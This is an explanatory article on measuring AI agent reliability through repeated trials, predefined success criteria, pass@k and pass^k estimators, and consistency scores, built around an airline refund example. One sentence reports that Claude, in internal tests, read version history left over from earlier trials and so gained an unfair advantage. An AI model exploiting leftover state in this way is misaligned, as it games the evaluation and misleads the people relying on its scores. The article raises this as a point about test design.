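# Evaluating AI agent reliability with repeated trials and predefined success criteria

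## Agents, tasks, success criteria and trials

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as searching files, changing records or running code. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair software and do office work, and they need to know how often an agent will succeed before they rely on it. Testers measure this by running each task several times and counting how many attempts meet conditions they wrote down beforehand. Reliability here means dependable success at assigned tasks. It does not cover whether an agent has good values or can withstand someone trying to subvert it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) limits the term in nearly the same way. This Princeton study takes its framework from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering.

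### Model, scaffold and environment

A language model only produces text, so it can't open a booking system on its own. A program around the model, called the scaffold, gives it instructions and a list of tools, such as a function that fetches a reservation. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the result to the text so far and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model writes a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps. The environment includes everything the tools can read or change, such as a database, a file system or a live website, as well as the customer in the conversation.

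A score on this kind of work always measures a model together with its scaffold and environment. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, makes the point about scaffolds explicitly, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as a model-scaffold pair. Changing the scaffold therefore creates a different agent, even if the model's name stays the same. In December 2025 the maintainers of Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*, a public leaderboard for customer-service agents, removed every result from one scaffold. The scaffold's file of worked demonstrations contained examples from the test itself, which made the scores worthless even though the models were not at fault.

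In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) count the prompt format and the model's settings as part of what a test measures. The score also depends on the software that runs the test, usually called the evaluation harness. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the harness for a coding agent fetches the code, hands over the task, starts the agent, applies its change, runs the tests and calculates the score. A fault in any of these steps lowers the score just as a fault in the agent would.

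### A refund request

Suppose an airline wants to test a service agent. The passenger and policy in this example are invented, but the set-up follows τ-bench, a family of customer-service tests from the company Sierra. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, in which the airline database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent has six tools for reading it and six for changing it. (Barres lists a third version, released in March 2026 with corrections to some tasks.) Another language model plays the passenger, following a short script.

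The passenger writes that a trip has fallen through and asks for a refund. The $240 basic economy ticket was booked at 9 p.m. yesterday, and it is now 11 a.m. The agent's instructions include the airline's written policy, which allows refunds on basic economy tickets only within 24 hours of booking and only to the card used to pay. Fourteen hours have passed, so the agent should cancel the reservation and return $240 to that card.

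The task consists of the starting database, the policy, the passenger's script and the success criterion. A success criterion is a condition, fixed before the test, that the finished task must meet to count as passed. Here the final database must match the correct one, which the tester makes by carrying out the right steps on a copy of the starting database. The reservation must show as cancelled, the card must show a $240 refund, and every other record must be unchanged. The last requirement is needed because an agent might pay the refund and also cancel the passenger's other trip. A program called the checker compares the two databases and returns pass or fail.

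The comparison doesn't include what the agent tells the passenger. An agent that confirms a refund it never issued will fail the check. Anthropic makes the same distinction between a flight-booking agent's closing message and whether the reservation exists in the database.

If the passenger had booked thirty hours ago, the correct final database would match the starting one, and the agent would pass by refusing. A test needs cases where the agent should act and cases where it should not. When Anthropic built tests for Claude's web search, it included questions the model should look up and questions it should answer from memory, since testing only the first kind tends to produce an agent that searches for nearly everything. An airline that tested only valid claims could end up with an agent that also refunds invalid ones.

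A trial is one complete attempt at the task from a fresh starting state. If the first trial cancels a reservation and nobody restores the database, the reservation is already gone when the second trial begins, so the agent faces a different task. Leftover data can also give an agent an unfair advantage, as Anthropic saw in some internal tests when Claude read the version history from earlier trials. If several trials fail because the same machine ran short of memory, those failures share one cause and are not independent.

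The trajectory is the full record of a trial. Bjarnason and colleagues write it as a sequence:

C₁, G₁, R₁, G₂, R₂, … , G_K, R_K

C₁ is the text the model starts from, here the policy and the passenger's first message. Each G is the model's output at one step, such as a request to fetch the reservation. Each R is what the environment returns, such as the reservation details or the passenger's next reply. K is the number of steps. The record should include the environment's text as well as the agent's, because the model generates each G from all the text before it.

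The pass rate is the share of trials that meet the success criterion. If the agent handles the refund correctly in seven trials out of ten, its pass rate on this task is 70%. The average pass rate over all the tasks in a test is called pass@1. Two related measures are pass@k, the probability that at least one of k trials passes, and pass^k, the probability that all k pass.

### Three kinds of checker

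Besides comparing databases, Barres and colleagues list four other ways to define success. For the refund, a tester could check whether a particular fact about the end state is true (the reservation's status is "cancelled"), whether the agent told the passenger the amount, whether the trajectory contains the expected tool calls, or whether a plain-language statement about the conversation is true, such as that the agent explained the 24-hour rule. Ordinary code can check most of these, but a person or language model has to judge the plain-language statement.

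Code that inspects the end state is fast and cheap, and it always gives the same result for the same database. It suits tasks with a definite outcome, such as moving money, creating a file or fixing software so that it passes its own tests. But it is rigid. It rejects correct answers in an unexpected form, and it can't be used to judge whether the refusal to the thirty-hour passenger was courteous. This rigidity does the most harm when the code checks the steps the agent took. An agent might correctly look up the customer before the reservation and still fail because the tester expected the reverse order. Anthropic therefore advises testers, in most cases, to grade what the agent produced rather than the steps it took.

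A language model acting as judge can assess qualities that code can't, such as tone, clarity and whether a long report covers the question. The judge receives the trajectory or the final product along with a written rubric, and returns a verdict. This method scales well and can handle unforeseen answers, but it adds a second fallible model. El Filali and Bedar point out that the verdicts inherit the judge's own biases and blind spots. The verdicts can also vary between runs. To separate this variation from the agents' own, *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test for agents that work with images and tools, ran its judge three times over the same stored trajectories and reports slightly different scores each time. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each rubric item, allowing judges to answer "Unknown", and regularly comparing their verdicts with those of human experts.

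Those experts are the third kind of checker. A person who knows airline service can judge cases that the code and the rubric don't cover, and for subjective work testers use expert judgement as the standard for assessing the other two. But people are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Running two hundred tasks ten times each produces two thousand conversations to read. In practice, people check samples and calibrate the model judges, models grade what needs reading, and code checks the rest. A tester can also combine these methods, for example by requiring both a database match and the model judge's approval.

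### Why the criterion comes first

If the airline runs ten trials of the refund task without a predefined criterion, it has to decide what counts as a pass after seeing the results. The agent might refund $240 to the passenger's card in six trials, issue a travel voucher for the same amount in three, and cancel the ticket without paying anything in one. A manager who wants to launch the agent could argue that a voucher compensates the passenger just as well and report a 90% pass rate. A colleague who distrusts the project could count only card refunds and report 60% from the same trials. A reader who sees only the final figure can't tell how much of it reflects the agent's performance and how much reflects the choice of criterion.

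Two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how to handle an unusual case, as Anthropic notes, and writing the test forces them to settle it. Its guide warns that teams that delay writing tests end up inferring the success criteria from a running system. By then, they can mistake the system's existing behavior for requirements, even if no one acts in bad faith.

Fixing the criterion early also makes it possible to check the criterion itself. Anthropic suggests checking whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a result, and whether a known correct solution passes. The telephone-support part of τ²-bench automates the second check. A program breaks something on a simulated phone, for example by switching on airplane mode, then applies the listed repairs and confirms that the criterion is met only after the last repair.

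A criterion set before the trials can still be wrong. Princeton HAL dropped 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, according to its *Benchmark* page, some because their answer keys contradicted the airline's own policy. The honest fix is to correct the criterion and rescore every trial, including those that had passed.

### Why identical trials end differently

Two trials with the same agent, passenger and database may go differently. The most familiar cause is sampling. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick less probable tokens. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one.

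Trials can differ even at temperature 0 because of how computers round numbers. They store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model does a huge number of these additions for each token.

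The order of additions can change from one trial to the next because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up long sums differently for large and small batches. How busy the server is therefore affects the rounding, and when two candidate tokens are almost tied, the rounding can determine which one ranks higher. Many engineers instead blame the parallel cores of a graphics processor, which may finish in a different sequence each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that this explanation is mostly wrong, because the operations a model normally uses to generate text add their numbers in a fixed order when the input is the same.

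The lab asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all thousand answers were identical. The fix slowed the server down considerably, and a tester who rents a model over the internet can't install it.

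Outputs can also vary with hardware, even at temperature 0. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found differences across types and numbers of processors, which were much smaller when the calculations kept more digits. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed, a common precaution, helps only with sampling and does not change the rounding.

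The environment can also make results vary between trials. Pages load slowly, servers return errors, and the model playing the passenger words its replies differently each time. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, adds that some designs call the model more often than others and so have more chances to run into a temporary problem. These causes are hard to tell apart. *PersonaTrail* (2026) tested agents on live websites at temperature 0 and attributed the remaining variation mainly to changes in the web, but some of it may well have come from the model's servers, since batching can change outputs even at temperature 0. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test on business software, restored its environment to an identical state before each run, and the runs still diverged, so a changed starting state was not the cause.

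A one-word difference between trials of an agent spreads, because each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. Bjarnason and colleagues observed this in a coding test where the agent had to add a feature to Django, a widely used web framework. Two trials at temperature 0 matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one began a sentence about searching for a certain piece of code and the other began one about checking the source. In the first trial, the agent then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, saw more of the surrounding code, found the right place and passed. Temperature 0 delayed the difference but did not prevent it; for another of their agents, it moved the typical first difference from the 5th token to the 56th.

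Trials of the refund task can diverge in the same way. In one trial, the agent first fetches the reservation, sees that it was made at nine o'clock last night, and pays the refund. In another, it first asks when the passenger booked. The passenger truthfully replies, "Yesterday," and the agent concludes that 24 hours have passed and refuses. Something similar seems to happen in working systems. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) tested a company's document-search agent ten times on each of 739 questions and traced each divergence to the step where it began, most often the one where the agent planned what to look up.

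An agent can reach the same outcome through different sequences of actions, so Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes separately from the consistency of trajectories. Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time, so an agent that correctly pays a passenger's refund in three trials out of ten is capable of the task. Outcome consistency is how often repeated trials of the same task end the same way, so an agent that wrongly refuses the refund in all ten trials is perfectly consistent.

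## How pass rates are calculated from repeated trials

An agent that passes seven of ten trials of the refund task has a pass rate of 70%. From the same results, a tester can estimate a chance of about 99% that at least one of three attempts passes, and about 29% that all three pass. A reader therefore needs to know which figure a test report gives and how the tester calculated it.

The calculations use two counts for each task, the number of trials n and the number of passes c. They assume that the trials are independent and that each has the same probability p of passing. The fraction c/n is an estimate of p, which can't be observed directly. Another ten trials of the refund task might well produce six passes or nine.

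If an agent passes c of its n trials on a task, pass@1 is the average of c/n over all tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that this equals the average score of separate runs of the test if every task has the same number of trials. They complain that researchers too often run each task only once and too rarely state the number of runs. With a single trial, c can only be 0 or 1, so a task the agent always passes looks the same as one it passed by luck.

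### Pass@k: at least one success

Pass@k comes from tests of models that write code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and tested it on 164 hand-written Python problems. A program passed if it gave the right results on prepared tests. Chen's team took the measure from Kulal and colleagues (2019), who generated k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed.

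A figure based on exactly k programs per problem depends heavily on luck. Chen's team instead generated 200 programs per problem and calculated how often a random selection of k would have included a success. To see how this works, imagine writing the result of each of the n trials on a card and drawing k cards without putting any back. The number of different hands is C(n, k), read "n choose k". The number of hands that contain only failures is C(n−c, k). The share of hands with at least one pass is therefore

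pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and the tester averages this value over all tasks. For the refund task, ten trials give 120 different hands of three. Only one of them consists of the three failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99.2%. If a task has fewer than k failures, no hand can consist entirely of failures and the estimate is 100%.

Pass@k is useful when someone can recognise a good attempt and discard the others, as a programmer with a reliable set of tests can. Chen's team compare it to having an oracle that already knows the tests and picks the best of k attempts. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems with one program each, and 77.5% with a hundred when the tests could be used to find a correct one. When the team instead chose the program whose tokens the model assigned the highest average probability, without running the tests, it solved 44.5%. Most of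 the gain from repeated attempts therefore depended on having the tests available. An airline can rarely discard a bad attempt in this way, because the attempt may already have sent money to the wrong card.

The best settings also depend on k. For one of the smaller Codex models, a temperature of 0.2 gave the highest pass@1 and 0.8 gave the highest pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one has to succeed.

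### Pass^k: success every time

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, the first version of the customer-service test, proposed pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k". They wanted a measure for work in which an agent meets the same kind of request over and over and has to get it right each time. The calculation uses the same cards but counts the hands that contain only passes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

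The refund task passed in seven of ten trials. Of the 120 possible sets of three trials, 35 contain only passes, so pass^3 for this task is 35/120, or 29.2%. The tester then averages pass^3 over all tasks. *τ-bench* uses pass^k to measure whether an agent can handle the same request when the conversation is worded differently.

For k = 1, both formulas reduce to c/n, so pass@1 and pass^1 are equal. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises. A "pass^k" score is hard to interpret unless the tester states the value of k.

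If k equals n, the only possible selection is the full set of trials, so pass^n is the share of tasks the agent passed every time, and pass@n is the share it passed at least once. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) use these two figures to sort tasks into those an agent solves consistently, inconsistently or never. One of their agents, running on GPT-5, had a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36% on a test of desktop computer tasks. It therefore solved about 36% of the tasks every time, 42% some of the time and 22% not at all.

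### Two agents with the same average

In a hypothetical test of ten tasks, two agents have known true probabilities of passing each task. Agent A always passes eight of the tasks and never passes the other two. Agent B passes each task 80% of the time.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agent B | 0.80 | almost 1 | 0.168 |

Agent A passes the same eight tasks each time, so its pass@8 and pass^8 are both 0.80. Agent B fails a given task eight times in a row with probability 0.2⁸, about three in a million, so its pass@8 is almost 1. It passes a given task eight times in a row with probability 0.8⁸, so its pass^8 is 0.168.

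A company that uses agent A can find the two tasks it always fails and give them to a person. Agent B has no such tasks, but if someone notices a failure, trying again will usually work.

The example also shows that raising an average pass rate to the power k gives the correct pass^k only if every task has the same probability of passing. The calculation gives 0.168 for both agents, which is right for B but far too low for A. When the probabilities differ, the tester has to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. For any set of tasks with a pass@1 of 0.80, the true pass^8 lies between B's 0.168 and A's 0.80. For example, an agent that always passes five of the ten tasks and passes each of the other five 60% of the time also has a pass@1 of 0.80, and its pass^8 is 0.508.

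Estimating pass^k by raising pass@1 to the kth power can produce a large error on real tests. Yao and colleagues found that an agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, had a pass@1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of roughly 25% on their online-shop tasks. Raising 0.61 to the eighth power would have given 2%.

Raising the average success rate to the power k gives the probability that an agent correctly serves k customers who each bring a randomly drawn task. If eight customers each bring a task drawn at random from the ten, agent B serves all eight correctly with probability 0.168. Agent A has the same probability, because it succeeds only if none of the eight brings one of the two tasks it always fails. Pass^k doesn't give this probability, because it describes the same task repeated k times.

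### Estimating pass^k from a few trials

In practice, a tester has only c and n to work from. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing agents on simulated users with different personalities, gives the example of an agent that passes eight trials out of ten (c = 8, n = 10). It uses the formula from *τ-bench*, which for k = 8 gives C(8, 8)/C(10, 8) = 1/45, or 2.2%. Schmid (2025), in the online explainer *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, gives the formula as (c/n)^k instead. For the same agent, this shortcut gives 0.8⁸, or 16.8%, more than seven times as much.

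The card-drawing formula, usually called the combinatorial estimator, is unbiased, meaning that if a tester repeated the whole experiment many times, the estimates would average out to the true value. Ten trials contain 45 sets of eight, and each set has probability p⁸ of containing only passes, so the expected number of all-pass sets is 45p⁸. The estimator divides the number of all-pass sets by 45, so its expected value is p⁸. The sets overlap, but expected values add whether or not the sets are independent. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, prove this for any k up to n. They also prove it for pass@k, as Chen and colleagues had done earlier.

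The shortcut is too high on average, because the eighth power raises the estimate more after a lucky result than it lowers it after an equally unlucky one. An agent with a true p of 0.8 may easily pass seven or nine trials out of ten, each one away from the expected eight. The shortcut gives 5.8% for seven passes and 43.0% for nine, which average 24.4%, well above the correct 16.8%. This happens with any curve that bends upward, a result known as Jensen's inequality. The following table gives both estimates for every outcome of ten trials by an agent whose true pass^8 is 16.8%.

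| Passes in ten trials | Probability if p = 0.8 | Combinatorial estimate of pass^8 | Shortcut estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20.0% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 | 20.1% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 6 or fewer | 12.1% | 0% | 1.7% or less |

Weighting each estimate by its probability gives an average of 16.8% for the combinatorial formula and 28.7% for the shortcut.

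The equivalent shortcut for pass@k, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, is too low on average. For an agent that passes 20% of the time, the true pass@8 is 83.2%, but the shortcut averages 71.3% with ten trials. Chen and colleagues found that the gap did not close even when n was more than five times k. They warn that a model can seem better just because the tester generated more samples, which makes comparisons between separate tests unfair.

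The shortcut's bias shrinks as n grows. For k = 3 and seven passes in ten trials, the shortcut gives 34.3% and the combinatorial formula gives 29.2%. In Schmid's example, which has the same k but 70 passes in 100 trials, the shortcut still gives 34.3%, while the combinatorial formula gives 33.9%.

The table also shows how noisy the unbiased estimate is. It can only be 100%, 20%, 2.2% or 0%, and it is 0% in nearly a third of such experiments. This happens because k is close to n. Each set of eight leaves out only two of the ten trials, so one failure leaves only 9 of the 45 sets without a failure, two failures leave one, and three leave none. For a single task, the shortcut is no more accurate, as both methods have a root mean squared error of about 30 percentage points.

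Even with 16 trials, the result of a single trial can change pass^8 substantially. Agarwal and colleagues ran a customer-support agent 16 times on a refund-eligibility task with each of several simulated personalities. The pass rate ranged from 0.88 to 0.94, while pass^8 ranged from 0.23 to 0.50. One trial accounts for that whole difference, because 14 passes in 16 trials give a pass^8 of 0.23 and 15 passes give 0.50.

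Ten trials can't establish an agent's true chance of passing eight times in a row, though published explanations often present such an estimate as the true chance. An agent with a true pass rate of 70% passes exactly eight trials out of ten about 23% of the time, and one with a true pass rate of 90% does so about 19% of the time. Their true chances of passing eight times in a row are 5.8% and 43.0%, and the ten results are compatible with either. Agarwal's team describe the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience, but eight users would also normally bring different requests. Schmid describes 34.3% as the chance that an agent will complete three consecutive rebookings, which is correct if the agent's true pass rate on each of them is exactly 70%. The explainer's formula uses c/n as that rate, but c/n is only an estimate of it.

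The combinatorial formula is much more useful for a large set of tasks than for one. Its estimates are too high for some tasks and too low for others, and these errors largely cancel in the average. The shortcut is biased upward, so averaging over tasks does not remove its error. If a tester ran agent B ten times on each of many tasks, the shortcut would put its pass^8 at about 0.29 instead of 0.168. It would be exact for agent A, whose pass rate on each task is always 0 or 1. The shortcut therefore makes an inconsistent agent look closer to a consistent one than it is.

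### When k is larger than n

A tester can't draw eight trials from a set of five, so the combinatorial formula gives no estimate when k is larger than n. Tironi and colleagues fill this gap with an assumption about how p varies from task to task. They suppose that its values follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β, or a blend of up to four such curves. A program finds the values that best fit the pass counts from all the tasks together. With a single curve, pass^k for any k is then

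pass^k = α/(α+β) × (α+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (α+k−1)/(α+β+k−1)

If α is 4 and β is 1, for example, the average pass rate is 4/5, or 0.80, the same as for agents A and B. The product for k = 8 simplifies to 4/12, so pass^8 is 0.333. At k = 16 it is 0.20, compared with 0.028 for agent B. The fitted curve includes some tasks that the agent almost never fails, and these keep pass^k from falling as fast.

Tironi's team tested the method on mathematics and science questions that various models had each answered 80 times. They estimated pass^60 from ten answers per question and compared the results with the combinatorial estimate from all 80. The method's average error was 4.9 percentage points, and the shortcut's was 12.0. But when k was no larger than n, the combinatorial formula was more accurate than the fitted curve in every comparison, and they recommend using it in those cases. They did not test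 the method on agents using tools to carry out tasks.

### The outcome consistency score

Pass^k falls when an agent's results vary, but it is also low when an agent fails the same tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues use a separate score for the variation alone. For one task it is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the observed pass rate, and the score for a test is the average over its tasks. The formula comes from the variance of pass-or-fail results, which is p(1 − p). This is largest for an even split, when it equals 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². The score is 0 for an even split and 1 when all trials end the same way.

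Agent A scores 1 because its pass rate on every task is either 1 or 0. Agent B scores 0.6², or 0.36, because its pass rate on every task is 0.8. An agent that failed every trial of every task would also score 1, so the score is informative only alongside a pass rate. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where Rabanser's team publish their results, lists one agent with an accuracy of 16.7% and an outcome consistency of 0.80, and another with an accuracy of 79.1% and a consistency of 0.81.

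The team's preprint used a different formula, which contained a mistake. According to Princeton's *Methodology*, the tester divided the variance of the trials by p(1 − p), the largest variance possible at that pass rate, subtracted the result from 1 and replaced any negative score with 0. This version used the sample variance, which statisticians use to estimate the spread of a whole population from a small sample. It divides the sum of squared differences from the average by one less than the number of trials.

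Suppose an agent passes four trials out of five. The squared differences add up to 0.8, and dividing by four gives a variance of 0.2. Since p(1 − p) is 0.16, the ratio is 1.25 and the score is −0.25, which becomes 0. Any mixture of passes and failures also gives 0, so an agent that passed 99 trials out of 100 would have scored the same as one that passed 50. The formula counted the tasks on which all trials agreed instead of measuring degrees of consistency. Four readers, Ben Crestel, Davi Valério, Jonathan Almeida and Adriana Prado, independently reported the mistake, and the final version of the paper has the corrected formula.

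Princeton attributes the error to the choice of variance, but the denominator also contributed to it. Dividing by the full number of trials would have made the variance p(1 − p), the same as the denominator, so the ratio would have been 1 and every mixed result would still have scored 0. The new formula works because it also replaces the denominator with 0.25, which doesn't change with the pass rate.

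The corrected score still depends on the number of trials. For agent B it would average 0.49 with five trials per task and 0.42 with ten, compared with 0.36 for its true pass rate. This is again because the curve bends upward. Princeton says it wants to describe the runs it observed rather than estimate a hypothetical population, and the formula does that correctly. But a score from five trials per task isn't comparable with one from ten.

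### Turning graded scores into passes

All these measures need each trial to be a pass or a failure, so when a checker returns a graded score, such as the weighted share of rubric items the agent met, the tester has to choose a threshold. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of 300 tasks ranging from scheduling to video editing, scores each trial from 0 to 1 and counts 0.75 or more as a pass. It runs each task three times. A task counts towards pass@3 if its best score reaches the threshold and towards pass^3 if its worst score does.

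The meaning of the pass threshold depends on how testers calculate the score. In *Claw-Eval*, task completion contributes 80% of the score and recovery from injected tool errors contributes 20%, but any forbidden action reduces the whole score to zero. When testers inject no errors, as in the main experiment, the agent automatically receives the full 20%. In that experiment, an agent that took no forbidden action therefore needed a completion score of only about 0.69 to pass.

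A threshold also discards information about how well a trial went. Under pass^3, an agent that scores 0.76 on all three trials passes the task, while one that scores 1.00, 1.00 and 0.74 fails it despite a much higher average. Average score and pass^3 can therefore rank models differently. On *Claw-Eval*'s text-based tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score and Claude Opus 4.6 the highest pass^3.

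Partial credit can turn a failed task into a pass. Agarwal and colleagues base half the score on the share of steps completed and half on the share of database fields that end up correct. An agent that stops after nine of ten steps with four of five fields correct scores 0.85. This trial would pass with a threshold of 0.75 but fail under an all-or-nothing criterion like the one in the refund task.

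Ye and colleagues checked how much their choice of threshold mattered by recalculating pass^3 for 14 models at other thresholds. Moving the threshold to 0.70 or 0.80 changed the order of at most about five of the 91 pairs of models, and moving it to 0.90 changed the order of about twelve. A tester who chose the threshold after seeing the scores could therefore move some models up or down the ranking.

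## Four views of what shows that an agent is reliable

Suppose the airline's agent has passed 90% of its trials. Researchers disagree about how much one can infer from this about its reliability. Some expect failures to disappear as agents become more capable, and point out that an agent can retry any task whose result it can check. Others treat success on every attempt as separate from capability, and think developers have to measure it and design for it. Researchers who audit tests worry more about the success criterion, because a faulty checker gives a wrong pass rate however many trials the tester runs. Where no checker exists, some hope to rely partly on the agent's own estimate of whether it succeeded.

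### Higher success rates and retries

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task with many steps. The agent gets each step right with probability p and can't repair an error, so it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Setting this equal to a target success rate s gives the length of task the agent can manage at that rate:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets 90% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing a 7-step task. At 99% accuracy per step, the task can be about 69 steps long for the same chance of success, and at 99.9%, about 693. Moving from 99% to 99.9% barely changes scores on short tasks, but it multiplies the length of task the agent can complete half the time by ten. Sinha's team therefore argues that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

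To test this, they gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked them to keep a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on the first turn. The formula is a simplification because accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models that saw their own earlier mistakes went on to make more. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

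An agent can also succeed dependably by retrying. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 essay on software engineering (SWE) from an AI safety organisation, describes agents that write a set of tests and then keep changing their program until it does better on them. A bad decision rarely ruins the task, because the agent can keep testing and fixing. The essay suggests that longer tasks become progressively easier to reach, since an agent that always notices and repairs its mistakes has no natural limit on how long it can work.

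In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in April 2025, Cotra and Narayanan debate whether reliability is a separate problem from capability. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubts that poor reliability is holding back agents with excellent capabilities. Cotra thinks agents are superhuman at some tasks but still worse than people at noticing their own errors and learning from a few examples. Once those abilities reach human level, Cotra argues, they could solve the reliability problem without developers having to collect huge amounts of data for each use.

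Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, replies that the gap between capability and reliability could in principle close quickly but probably won't. Cotra asks what would change his mind, and they settle on a small team building an agent that reliably shops or plans a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan would find that "super convincing".

None of these writers claims that an average pass rate is all a tester needs. Redwood's essay distinguishes the length of task an agent completes half the time from the much shorter length it completes 90% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues, who criticize the view, give its bluntest version as an objection to their own work: an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so sufficiently capable agents don't need a separate reliability test. They accept this for an agent that never fails. But agents still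 fail on realistic tasks, and testers keep writing harder ones. Until that changes, an average can hide the difference between an agent that fails the same tasks every time and one that fails at random, like A and B in the earlier example.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say in *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to the study, that an agent would have to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable to do high-stakes work unsupervised. An airline with 10,000 refund requests a day would still get ten wrong every day at 99.9%, and one every ten days at 99.999%. The three authors expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the previous one, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. Redwood's argument about error recovery supports a more optimistic view, but only for work that an agent can check with little effort.

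### Success every time

By the formula for task length, an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right can complete a 693-step task 50% of the time, but for a 99% success rate the task can have only 10 steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found no agent that was perfect at every step of a non-trivial task, and concludes that every agent will fall below any fixed target success rate if the task is long enough. This follows only if agents can't repair their errors. The agents in that study rarely did, whereas Redwood's agents had tests that showed them what to fix.

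Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, calls a 50% success rate on a six-hour task "essentially useless" because work often consists of several such tasks in a row. At that rate, an agent would complete three in a row only one time in eight.

Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for agents that may have millions of conversations with customers. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline that refunds one passenger and turns away another in identical circumstances, which could damage its reputation and expose it to legal claims.

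In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) make a similar argument about language models answering single questions. They distinguish a model's ceiling, the hardest problems it can solve at least once, from its floor, the easy problems it gets right every time. Most tests measure the ceiling. They argue that people can't tell where to use a model that solves one problem and fails a nearly identical one, so their test requires correct answers on repeated tries and on close variants of each question. The best models did much worse under this rule than on single tries.

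If consistency is a separate property, developers can work on it directly. According to *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), successful trials of a task tend to share a typical sequence of tool calls, and random sampling can make a capable agent drift away from it. A developer could extract that sequence and intervene when the agent departs from it. This would help most on tasks the agent sometimes passes. An agent that always follows the wrong sequence lacks the capability for the task, and guidance about the sequence would not fix that.

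Rabanser and colleagues explain their wider definition of reliability by comparing an agent with a coworker. A reliable coworker gets the same thing right every day, copes with imperfect conditions, admits to being unsure, and makes mistakes that others can fix. The researchers call these qualities consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and designed twelve measures of them so that a higher pass rate would not automatically raise the scores.

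The same researchers acknowledge that more consistency isn't always better. A writing assistant that produced the same story every time would do its job badly. A coding agent that always follows one plan is easy to audit but may adapt badly to surprises. Training an agent to behave the same way each time could also stop it from discovering better methods. The researchers say testers should therefore choose and weight the measures to suit the use.

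Much of this objection concerns identical output, which pass^k doesn't require. A writing assistant that produces five different stories that all fit the brief has passed five trials out of five. The objection is stronger for brainstorming, where one good idea in ten may be enough and pass@k is the better measure. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may still be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but Rabanser and colleagues would not let it act alone.

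### The comparison with aviation and nuclear power

Rabanser and colleagues take their four qualities from industries where a failure can kill people. Aviation standards require flight-critical software to behave the same way every time. US nuclear regulators set mandatory response times for reactor computers, and risk analysts model thousands of ways a reactor could fail. Aircraft certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In all these industries, good average performance is not enough, because engineers also need to know how a system fails and how badly.

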